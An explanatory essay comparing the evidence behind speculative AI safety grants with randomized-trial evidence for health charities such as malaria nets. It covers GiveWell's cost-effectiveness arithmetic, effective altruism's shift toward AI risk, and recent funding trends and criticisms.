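# Evidence standards when comparing speculative AI risk work with proven interventions

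## What counts as evidence when choosing where to give

Donors who want a fixed sum to do as much good as possible have to compare programmes backed by very different kinds of evidence. Some charities deliver malaria nets, vaccines or vitamin supplements, and researchers have measured the main effects of these in randomized trials. Such trials assign people or places by chance to receive a programme or not, so that researchers can credit later differences to the programme. AI safety work aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI through research, policy work, evaluation and the training of people. No trial has tested whether it achieves this aim, and the case for it rests mainly on argument, forecasts and experiments on AI models.

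The comparison comes up often in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. People often call programmes backed by trials "proven programmes". The term is fair for the main effect of a bed net or a vaccine, but misleading if it suggests that anyone knows the exact cost of saving a life. A speculative bet is a grant whose expected benefit rests mainly on argument and judgement, because nobody has measured its final effect.

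### Two grants of about $10 million

In August 2025 GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donors' money to them, recommended a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for a malaria net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). An earlier grant had paid for the 4.4 million nets. The new money was for shipping them, registering households, training staff and handing out the nets.

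GiveWell (2026) published its cost-effectiveness estimate for the grant, that is, a calculation of the good done per unit of money. Reaching one child under five costs about $24, counting the nets as well as their delivery, so $9.6 million covers roughly 400,000 children. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway. That share is GiveWell's guess at the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant, and it leaves about 300,000 children whom the campaign newly protects. Each gets around 1.5 years of protection, in a place where malaria kills about 1.1% of young children a year, and nets cut those deaths by about half:

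300,000 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.5 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted

After further adjustments, GiveWell estimates a cost of $3,700 per life saved. The figure of 2,500 deaths averted is an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. In some outcomes the nets wear out early, or malaria is rarer in Ituri than modeled, and the grant averts far fewer deaths.

The AI grant is newer, dating from 2026, when Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, approval came 12 days after the first conversation. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the money is for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring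 up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work alongside people who build the most advanced models. The institute aims to develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI.

This suggests a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a grant is supposed to lead to its final benefit. Mathematicians learn how frontier models work, and some of them produce better ways to measure risk. Developers or governments then use the measurements to fix or hold back dangerous systems, which makes a catastrophe less likely. The public accounts describe only the early steps, and the later ones are inferred. Coefficient Giving's announcement contains no estimate of lives saved or risk reduced.

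Part of this contrast is in how much the funders wrote down. GiveWell's page for Ituri gives ranges for most inputs and seven dated predictions, including an 80% chance that the campaign would start by December 2026 and a 40% chance that GiveWell would later find net use in Ituri more than 10% below the national average. When Open Philanthropy made four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, it published a few sentences of explanation. A funder could close that gap by writing more down, but it would still have no equivalent of the "0.5" in the net calculation, because nobody has measured how much a mathematics institute lowers the chance of a disaster.

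### Is the problem real, does the remedy work, does this donation add anything?

Asking whether a grant has good evidence behind it can mean asking whether the problem is real and large, whether the remedy works, or whether this particular donation adds anything. Arguments about giving often confuse these questions. Supporters of bed nets treat strong trial results as strong evidence for the whole case, and supporters of AI safety work sometimes move from "the danger is serious" to "this grant reduces it" without separate evidence for the second claim.

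The size of the problem has to be estimated, because the net trials do not measure how many children malaria kills in the DRC today and death records there are poor. For a later and much bigger grant, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) averaged three estimates of the share of Congolese children who die before the age of five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%, giving 8.4%). It then estimated that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths. Deaths that malaria causes directly account for 35.5 points of the 56, and the rest comes from assuming that for each direct death, malaria contributes to another 0.569 deaths. GiveWell thinks the 56% could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction. As a cross-check, it cites a study in Sierra Leone that took tissue samples from 294 children who had died and found malaria in the causal chain for 43%.

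The malaria death rate, which measures the size of the problem, is the least certain number in the Ituri estimate, and it affects the result more than one might expect for a proven programme. Varying it across GiveWell's middle range, from 0.44% to 1.8%, changes the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from 6 to 25 times GiveWell's benchmark for good giving. Varying the effect of nets across its middle range changes the estimate only from 13 to 19 times the benchmark.

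Trials are well suited to testing whether nets work. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) relies on a review of 23 trials, run between 1985 and 2002, which found that handing out nets cut malaria cases by about 45%. Internal validity is how well a study shows cause and effect in the setting where it was done, which here means whether the nets caused that drop in the villages studied. GiveWell considers the trials sound and reduces the estimated effect by only 5%.

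External validity is how well a result carries over to other places, times or systems. In this case, the question is whether results from villages in the 1990s are a good guide to Ituri in 2026. GiveWell takes off another 5% for general differences and makes separate, larger corrections for known ones, such as mosquitoes' resistance to the usual insecticide. The trials also followed people for no more than two years, while campaigns are usually three years apart. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that an estimate holds for the people in the trial, and that extending it to anyone else, even the wider population from which the sample came, needs its own justification.

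GiveWell looked for such a justification before making its larger DRC grant. Net campaigns there reach different provinces at different times, so its researchers used a 2023–24 national survey to compare child deaths in households that lived fairly near each other but on opposite sides of a provincial border, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that recent campaigns were associated with fewer infections and fewer child deaths. Because chance did not decide who got nets first, the comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial, but it covers the DRC and modern nets, which the trials do not.

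A trial's control group shows what happens to people without nets, but not whether another funder would buy the nets if a particular donor didn't. In 2023 GiveWell put the chance of that at 20% to 60%, depending on the country and campaign. For Ituri, it first reduced the estimated value of a donation by 15% to account for this possibility. It lowered the reduction to about 5% in 2025, after the United States sharply cut foreign aid and the Global Fund, a major international financier of malaria programmes, had to shrink its budgets. This change raised the estimated value of buying nets without any new trial evidence, because other funders were buying fewer of them.

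The larger grant provides $276 million for 92 million nets, but GiveWell expects only about 46 million of them to be extra. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets; with it, the Global Fund will spend that money on delivery alone. A donor who divided the cost by all 92 million nets would therefore underestimate the cost of each extra net, though GiveWell still expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths.

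The relevant measure is always the marginal effect of a donation, meaning what it adds to the funding already there. In an invented example from GiveWell (2021), the first $1 million for nets goes to the worst-affected areas and saves lives at $5,000 each, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves lives at $8,000 each. For the mathematics institute, a further $1 million would fund the work it would do after spending its first $10 million, which might be much better or much worse than the average.

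The same three questions apply to the AI grant, but trials don't answer any of them. On the size of the problem, the funder cites expert opinion and the direction of the technology. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for safety research said that many AI researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that such systems might be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers did not intend. By 2026, Coefficient Giving was describing transformative AI as possible within a few years. These are reasons for concern, but they don't provide a death rate.

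Some grantees do not promise a solution. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* commits the organisation either to faster progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or to finding evidence of why the problem is hard. Such a grant can succeed by producing bad news. That is reasonable to fund, though it makes the benefit harder to count in lives.

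Here too, it is unclear whether another donation adds anything, because funding is growing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Longview Philanthropy at $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation going from nothing to $250 million over the same period. A promising project is therefore more likely than before to get funded without any particular donor. Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. If people are the bottleneck, extra money helps mainly when it brings new people in, as the mathematics institute aims to do.

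### Why nobody can run a trial on a global catastrophe

A trial needs a comparison group that goes without the programme and enough cases for chance to even out. Efforts to prevent a one-off global catastrophe have neither, because there is only one world and everyone in it shares the outcome.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 2%, and a grant lowers it to 1.9%. With eight billion people alive, the grant would save an expected eight million lives. But if no catastrophe happens, an observer learns almost nothing about whether the grant worked, because that outcome was 98.0% likely without the grant and 98.1% likely with it. To detect the difference with the usual statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real effect), researchers would need about 300,000 worlds with the grant and 300,000 without it.

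By the same calculation, if malaria kills 1.1% of unprotected children a year and bed nets halve that, a one-year trial needs roughly 4,200 children in each group. Real trials need more, because they usually randomize whole villages and because causes of death are hard to establish, but field researchers can still run them.

Smaller AI accidents recur, and counting them helps estimate how often systems fail. Using those counts to estimate the chance of a global disaster requires assuming that small failures and very large ones have similar causes, and counting more small failures does not test that assumption.

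### The steps that researchers can still test

Nobody will count the 2,500 deaths averted in Ituri either. GiveWell plans to review how many nets reached homes and to study surveys of net use 9, 18 and 27 months after the campaign. The review checks what GiveWell calls outputs, the measurable activities that a donation pays for, and the surveys check whether people use the nets. The outcome, children's survival, is calculated. For both grants, then, follow-up covers the intermediate steps and the final benefit is inferred. The difference is that for nets, researchers elsewhere have measured how sleeping under one affects survival.

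Several steps in the institute's causal chain could also be tested. If more than 30 suitable mathematicians applied, the institute could run a randomized trial by choosing among them by lottery and checking two years later how many in each group were working on AI safety. Researchers could test the institute's risk measures by using them to predict how a model will behave in new situations and then checking the predictions. Anyone could check whether AI developers had adopted the methods.

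Researchers can copy an AI model, apply a safety technique to one copy, leave the other alone and run both thousands of times, which no village trial can match. These experiments can have excellent internal validity, but their external validity is weak because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. The results of a 1995 bed net trial may likewise not hold for the mosquitoes of 2026, but researchers can catch those mosquitoes and test them.

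Donors have to draw on several kinds of evidence. Trials test whether a remedy works, and follow-up checks show whether a charity delivered it and people used it. Where the harm has not yet happened, donors have to rely mostly on argument and forecasts. Experiments on AI models test safety techniques on existing systems, while programme evaluations examine what grantees did with their money and what would have happened without it. Historical precedents, such as public spending on defences against rare disasters, help show how much proof societies have required when waiting for it was dangerous. An estimate based on weaker evidence deserves a heavier discount towards the donor's prior, meaning what they believed before seeing it.

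## How effective altruism moved from trials to AI risk

Some of the people who urged donors to demand trial evidence, including Holden Karnofsky, later became major funders of AI safety work. In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which at first looked for charities that were "proven, cost-effective, scalable". In 2016, while helping to lead Open Philanthropy, he called work on AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors.

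GiveWell relied on existing research, which Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, credits to development economists. Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee ran trials of health and anti-poverty programmes years before anyone used the term "effective altruism", and they won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for this work. GiveWell turned such findings into recommendations for ordinary donors. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which also began with global poverty and whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

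### An early argument about AI

Karnofsky recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account from 2016, that he met people worried about AI in the same year he co-founded GiveWell. They wrote mostly about rationality, on blogs such as Overcoming Bias and later Less Wrong. They told him about Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the alignment of very powerful AI systems. They also told him about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the best way to do good is to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

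Karnofsky found the subject fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but he hesitated because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that an idea with so little support had strong arguments against it, even if he didn't know what they were. Many of MIRI's supporters also told him the goal was so important that even a minute chance of success made MIRI the best charity. Both he and MIRI rejected that reasoning.

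In 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project for ideas that did not fit its "proven" formula. Karnofsky still argued that year that donors should heavily discount high estimates with little evidence behind them. GiveWell Labs later grew into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Karnofsky's 2012 critique, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", explained why he would not recommend MIRI. The institute had no impressive endorsements or achievements, and its staff seemed unwilling to put their views to measurable tests. He also objected on technical grounds to MIRI's assumption that future AI systems would be agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. He thought they might instead be tools, like a map service that works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. No MIRI supporter gave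 him a good reason to expect agents, and he guessed that this was why computer scientists ignored the institute.

Karnofsky wanted signs that qualified outsiders took the argument seriously and that the institute could do what it had set out to do. He did not object to the lack of a randomized trial. Funders can ask for such signs even when nobody can measure the final benefit.

### The dispute of 2015

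In the summer of 2015, Dylan Matthews of Vox attended the movement's conference at Google's offices in California. The headline of his article ended with the words "I came away … worried." NextBillion reprinted the headline and the article's opening as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews agreed with the movement's aims but thought it was drifting from global poverty towards computer science research.

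Several people at the conference had described poverty as a "rounding error" next to AI risk. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes Matthews's account of their argument that, if 10^52 people might live in the future, even a tiny improvement in the odds that they will exist outweighs anything a poverty programme can do. Matthews objected that one could defend almost anything this way.

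He also thought the movement was dominated by white men from the tech industry, whose ideas increasingly reflected their "class position and interests", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, published a reply. Its staff conceded that effective altruists could be self-congratulatory and should become more diverse, and they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty. They said that a minority of members focused on AI, and they did not accept that the movement had lost its way. They wrote that comparing charities working on the same problem was only half of its purpose, and that the other half was deciding which problems to work on. They admitted that concern about superintelligent machines was speculative, but argued that some people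 should study the risk before it became urgent.

The reply was a better defense of studying AI risk than of the arithmetic. Someone can think AI risk deserves study without accepting that 10^52 possible people settle the matter, and that was roughly Karnofsky's position.

### Karnofsky's three changes of mind

In 2016, Karnofsky described how his views had changed on AI risk, the effective altruism community, and how much metrics and feedback loops should count when judging a project.

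On AI, Karnofsky mainly changed his explanation for the experts' silence. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues had no particular argument against MIRI's questions, but had little interest in them or feared looking unserious. He skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher raise his own point about tools and agents. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he concluded that the strong counterarguments he had been assuming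 did not exist.

He had also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning seemed to produce systems whose workings were very hard to inspect.

Karnofsky's prediction about how experts would react had failed. That was a good reason to stop treating their silence as evidence against the risk, but it was much weaker evidence that a grant could reduce the risk.

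His second change of mind, a higher opinion of the effective altruism community, contributed to the first by making him more inclined to believe that the community's arguments were sound. This reasoning could be circular if the community's arguments about AI were part of what had impressed him. He defended his view by arguing that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

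The third change was in standards of evidence. Karnofsky became more optimistic about risky, long-term projects, which give funders few early measurements, and therefore more willing to fund work on future AI. Open Philanthropy called its approach hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. It also deliberately gave a few individuals a large say in choosing causes, so Karnofsky's change of mind affected funding far more than most people's would have.

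### Funding by cause

In 2012 almost all of the movement's money went to global health. By one estimate, global health received $185 million in 2019, or 44% of the total, and work on the long-term future, including AI and pandemics, received $116 million, or about 28%. By another estimate, global health received 54% in 2022. The two estimates cover different funders, so global health's share may not have risen between those years.

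*Historical EA funding data* (2025), compiled by Jacco Rubens, is more useful for trends. It combines grant records from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and several smaller funders, removes duplicate grants and adjusts for inflation. Between 2022 and 2024, global health funding fell by 9% and funding for long-term and existential risks fell by 13%. Spending on AI grew within the second category, but on these figures the movement as a whole did not shift from global health to long-term risk over those two years.

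The series leaves out some funders, including the foundation linked to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. That foundation had given away about $160 million by September 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed in a fraud. Rubens originally concluded that the movement's total funding was falling, then dropped the claim when readers supplied missing data. Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) included more funders in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem* and estimated that effective giving had grown to about $1.2 billion in 2024.

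The contrast looks much sharper in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million in grants that year, according to Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026). Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. The figures come from the *EA Grants Database*, a website that gathers the grants major funders publish.

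Those grants came from only one funder. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025, some of it Coefficient Giving's money. Together the two gave between about $420 million and $570 million to global health, depending on how much of Coefficient Giving's $150 million is already in GiveWell's total. That is close to the $490 million for long-term risks. AI safety had become the main cause of the movement's largest funder, but the movement still spent about as much on health as on long-term risks.

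### GiveWell's growth

GiveWell's growth suggests that effective altruists have not abandoned trials. It raised $415 million in its 2024 reporting year and $616 million in 2025. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its research team grew from 38 people to 79 in two years, and it had committed over $400 million by the middle of 2026. It expects to exceed $1 billion for the year.

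Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, which is also expanding its AI safety funding. In December 2025 it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later it raised the sum to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The largest grant it has ever announced is $276 million for malaria nets in the DRC, of which Coefficient Giving provided $212 million and GiveWell the rest.

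Coefficient Giving calls the $1 billion a one-off surge. It mainly wants charities to expand in time to use the much larger sums it expects for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. It warns that this money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. Expecting transformative AI was another reason to spend more on health aid such as bed nets now. If transformative AI goes well, Coefficient Giving reasons, the world could become so much richer that it needs less health aid later, so a fixed health budget does more good if donors spend it sooner.

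GiveWell and Coefficient Giving still judge evidence differently. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers at each organisation estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. Its estimates for its own grants, which include riskier policy and research work, were about three times as high as GiveWell's. The exercise covered global health and wellbeing, where both organisations have long experience, and they would probably disagree more about AI grants. Coefficient Giving gave the two sets of judgements equal weight and admitted that it was probably mildly biased towards its own work.

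GiveWell has also become more flexible. For three years it offered donors a choice between the Top Charities Fund, for those who wanted the most certainty, and the All Grants Fund, for those who wanted to back the highest-impact opportunities it had found. In late 2026, GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* recommended the All Grants Fund to donors in general. The reason it gives is the scale of GiveWell's plans, which include at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032 and more than $1 billion for other programmes in 2027 alone. GiveWell wants to be free to move money between its top charities, pilots of new programmes and research. Hassenfeld, now its chief executive, has put 80% of his family's annual donation into the All Grants Fund, which he said could also support "more speculative opportunities".

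That change requires donors to accept less certainty about any particular grant. GiveWell made a different change when it lowered its funding threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark in 2026. A programme at 6 times the benchmark is expected to do less good per dollar than one at 8 times, but the evidence for it may be just as strong.

### Anthropic's money and the movement's critics

Other parts of the movement turned more openly towards AI. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, decided in 2025 to focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well. In an essay that October, MacAskill wrote that some insiders now saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade as AI safety became its own field, while others wanted a return to global health and animal welfare. He wanted the movement to continue its health work and to help society prepare more broadly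 for very advanced AI, including the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power. Open Philanthropy changed its name the following month.

A much larger source of money appeared when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that two Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charities did the most good when they were doctoral students. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) notes that Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010.

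Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Most of their shares may stay locked up for up to a year. Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, and it matches employees' donations of shares, in some cases three to one. Nobody yet knows how much of this will go to AI safety or global health.

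Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified hoarding wealth. Scharpf points out that Anthropic's filing devotes more than 90 pages to risks, including catastrophe, while the company's founders get credit for generosity.

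Davis argues that AI safety grants support conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small, privileged group around the tech industry, and that much safety research has made AI products perform better without making them safe.

Moskovitz and Tuna have partly addressed conflicts of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that in 2025 the couple moved their stake to an unnamed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. But if the nonprofit still holds the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic prospers, and people who depend on such money may hesitate to support measures that would hurt the company.

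Davis's charge applies more to fellowships than to malaria nets, which go to families with no connection to the movement. Paying people inside a field is normal when the aim is to build that field. But AI safety funders depend heavily on expert judgement, and many of the experts know each other or receive money from the same few sources. Reviewers with no stake in the grants would be more useful here than in a programme whose results can be checked with a survey.

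### Standards, beliefs or membership?

GiveWell relaxed its demand for proof in 2011, when it announced GiveWell Labs, and Karnofsky still turned MIRI down in 2012. The looser standard made it possible to fund AI safety work, but he came to support it only after his beliefs about expert opinion and the technology had changed. The main evidence for this sequence is his own recollection, though the 2011 announcement and the 2012 critique were public at the time.

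GiveWell kept funding health programmes while the movement added a second standard of evidence, used mostly by a different organisation. For several years, most of the growth in funding was under the second standard, but by 2026 funding under both was growing fast.

It is harder to tell how much new members contributed to the shift. Karnofsky's circle included people worried about AI from 2007, so newcomers didn't introduce the idea, but recruitment may have strengthened it later. Open Philanthropy's grants for building up the field of catastrophic risk tripled between 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 they were still twice the 2021 level. MacAskill has observed that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. This fits Matthews's suspicion that a movement full of tech workers would favour problems that tech workers can work on, but it would also fit if progress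 in AI had persuaded existing members. Surveys that followed the same people for years could help distinguish these explanations by showing how many had changed their minds and how many had joined already convinced.

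## Randomized trials behind the leading health charities

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four charities. The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets, and Malaria Consortium gives young children preventive malaria medicine in the rainy season. Helen Keller Intl supplies vitamin A, and New Incentives pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to bring babies in for routine vaccines. For the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell estimates an average cost per life saved of $5,500 for nets, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for the vaccination payments and $3,500 for vitamin A. It rates the evidence for vitamin A, the cheapest programme per life saved, as "very strong" and the evidence for the other three as "exceptionally strong".

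The trials behind these programmes measured deaths, illness or vaccinations in particular places, often decades ago. To turn those results into a cost per life saved, GiveWell needs surveys, disease models and a good deal of judgement.

### What the trials found

GiveWell relies on a 2018 review of net trials by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* covers 23 trials with more than 275,000 people in total, but the trials are all more than 20 years old. Five of them, with about 200,000 participants, compared treated nets with no nets and counted child deaths from all causes. Deaths were 17% lower with nets, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) of 11% to 23%. In those settings, nets saved about 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Malaria cases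 were 45% lower (95% confidence interval 36% to 52%), based on five trials, only one of which also counted deaths.

There is less evidence that the insecticide itself saves lives. In the pooled results of two trials, a third fewer children died with treated nets than with untreated ones, but the confidence interval runs from 64% fewer deaths to 23% more. The evidence is clearer for cases of the deadliest type of malaria, which were 42% lower with treated nets (22% to 56%). This comparison has become more important as mosquitoes have grown resistant, because a net whose insecticide no longer works is roughly an untreated net.

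Health workers give seasonal malaria medicine to every young child in an area, sick or not, as a full course of treatment in each of the four months when malaria is most common. According to *Essential interventions for child health*, an overview from 2014, children in the pooled trials had 74% fewer bouts of malaria while they were getting the medicine (interval 62% to 83%) and 73% fewer severe cases (24% to 90%). After the doses stopped, their malaria rates were about the same as everyone else's. The figures come from a Cochrane review of seven West African trials, mostly from the 2000s, with about 12,600 children. Too few children died for the trials to show an effect on deaths. The estimate was 34% fewer deaths, with an interval from 69% fewer to 39% more. The case that the medicine saves lives therefore depends on the reasonable assumption that preventing severe malaria prevents deaths.

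The most recent trial is of New Incentives. It is also the most direct, because it tested the charity's own programme in the region where the charity still works. Between 2017 and 2020, the research organisation IDinsight randomly assigned clinics in three northern Nigerian states to offer the payments or not, and the share of infants with all their vaccines roughly doubled. The trial measured vaccinations rather than deaths, so to estimate lives saved, GiveWell has to add separate evidence on how well each vaccine works and how many children die of each disease.

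The trial also could not show what happens when the payments stop. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), a review of weaknesses in its own research, concludes that vaccination rates would then probably be slightly lower than if the programme had never existed. This conclusion cut the programme's estimated value by 10% to 30% in states where New Incentives might expand. GiveWell had also assumed that the share of unvaccinated infants would shrink by 5% a year without payments, but newer surveys suggested 2%, which raised the estimate by 8% to 20%.

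### From a trial result to a cost per death

To estimate cost-effectiveness from trial results, GiveWell's 2023 model for Uganda starts from the 45% fall in malaria cases rather than the 17% fall in deaths. The fall in deaths depends on the share of child deaths that malaria caused in the trial areas, which varies a lot from place to place.

The 45% is an average over everyone who received nets, including people who didn't use them. About 70% did, so the effect of actually sleeping under a net is 45% ÷ 70%, or 64%. GiveWell takes off 11% for insecticide resistance and 5% each for study quality and differences in setting:

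0.64 × 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

It then assumes that nets reduce malaria deaths by the same proportion as malaria cases. Some trial evidence supports this, since severe malaria fell by 44%, almost exactly as much as ordinary malaria. However, only two trials measured severe malaria, and the interval is wide (18% to 62%).

Next comes the death rate. A global disease model estimates that malaria kills 0.24% of Ugandan children under five each year. As in its DRC estimate, GiveWell adds deaths to which malaria contributes, here 0.75 for each direct one, which brings the rate to about 0.41%. Because 70% of Ugandan children were already sleeping under nets, the rate for unprotected children must be higher than this average:

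0.41% ÷ (1 − 0.70 × 0.51) ≈ 0.64%

The last step is the cost of reaching a child. Delivering a net costs $4.25, people use 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each one in use, and 17% of those people are under five. That works out at about $22 per young child, so $1 million covers 45,000 of them. With two years of effective protection each, the total is about 89,000 child-years, and the number of deaths averted follows:

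89,000 × 0.0064 × 0.51 ≈ 290

This gives about $3,400 per death averted, before GiveWell makes deductions for problems at the charity and for money other funders would have spent on nets anyway.

| Input | Value for Uganda | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in malaria cases among people given nets | 45% | Trials |
| Share of people in the trials who used their nets | 70% | Trials |
| Effect lost to insecticide resistance | 11% | Laboratory tests on wild mosquitoes, and a model |
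| Discounts for study quality and for differences in setting | 5% each | Judgement |
| Fall in deaths for a given fall in cases | Equal | Judgement, with some trial support |
| Children under five killed by malaria each year | 0.24% | Model |
| Extra deaths to which malaria contributes | 0.75 per direct death | Judgement |
| Children already using nets | 70% | Model |
| Cost per net delivered | $4.25 | Price projections and past spending |
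| Share of nets in use | 63% | Trials, with a judged 10% reduction |
| People under each net in use | 1.8 | Surveys, with a judged 6% reduction |
| Under-fives as a share of net users | 17% | Population data |
| Years of effective protection | 2 | Field studies of worn nets, and judgement |
| Deduction for problems at the charity | 4% | Judgement |
| Deduction for other funders' money | 32% | Judgement |

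Applying the last two deductions to the number of children's deaths averted gives a cost of about $5,200 per death averted. GiveWell also estimates that the nets prevent about 70 deaths among older children and adults, for whom it guesses that nets work 80% as well. Including those deaths lowers the cost to about $4,200 per death averted. The full model has more steps than this and gives roughly $5,000.

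Only the first two numbers in the table come straight from trials, and they are among the least uncertain. For many of the inputs, GiveWell asked its staff for a middle range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true value. The range for the malaria death rate was 0.3% to 0.9%. The range for the deduction for other funders' money was 14% to 58%, and going from the low end to the high end would by itself cut the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from 20 times GiveWell's benchmark to 10 times.

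Errors like these can compound. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading*, a critique of the 2021 version of the model, argues that the true cost of saving a life could be $20,000 or more. The 2023 model can also produce a figure that high. Its cost rises from $5,000 to about $23,000 if the death rate, the years of protection and the deduction for other funders are all at the pessimistic end of their middle ranges, and falls to about $2,400 if all three are at the optimistic end. If the inputs are independent, all three would be that bad or worse only about one time in 64, but none of them would need to take an extreme value.

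GiveWell has since found a clear error in the model, which assumed that 5% to 10% of people would get nets without a campaign because that was the share in the trials' control groups in the 1980s and 1990s. GiveWell now thinks that 25% to 30% of young children would use a net anyway, and this lowered the estimated value of net campaigns by 20% to 25%. Even so, more recent estimates of the cost per life saved are lower than the one for Uganda, at about $4,300 in GiveWell's December 2024 calculation for Nigeria and $3,700 for the Ituri grant. The Ituri estimate is lower mainly because malaria kills far more children there, so a thousand child-years under a net avert about 5.5 deaths, compared with 3.3 in the Uganda model.

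A cost per life saved also omits part of the benefit GiveWell expects. In its Uganda model, 32% of the benefit comes from higher adult income for children who avoid malaria. No trial has tested this effect. GiveWell relies on two studies of twentieth-century malaria eradication campaigns in the Americas and India, which together imply that each childhood case averted raises adult income by 2.15%. Both studies found gains only for men. GiveWell cuts the estimate by 70% because it doubts the studies would replicate, and by another 10% for differences in setting, leaving 0.6%. It discounts the long-run effects of deworming even more steeply. GiveWell says it is nervous that so much of the total estimated benefit depends on speculative evidence.

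### The dispute over vitamin A

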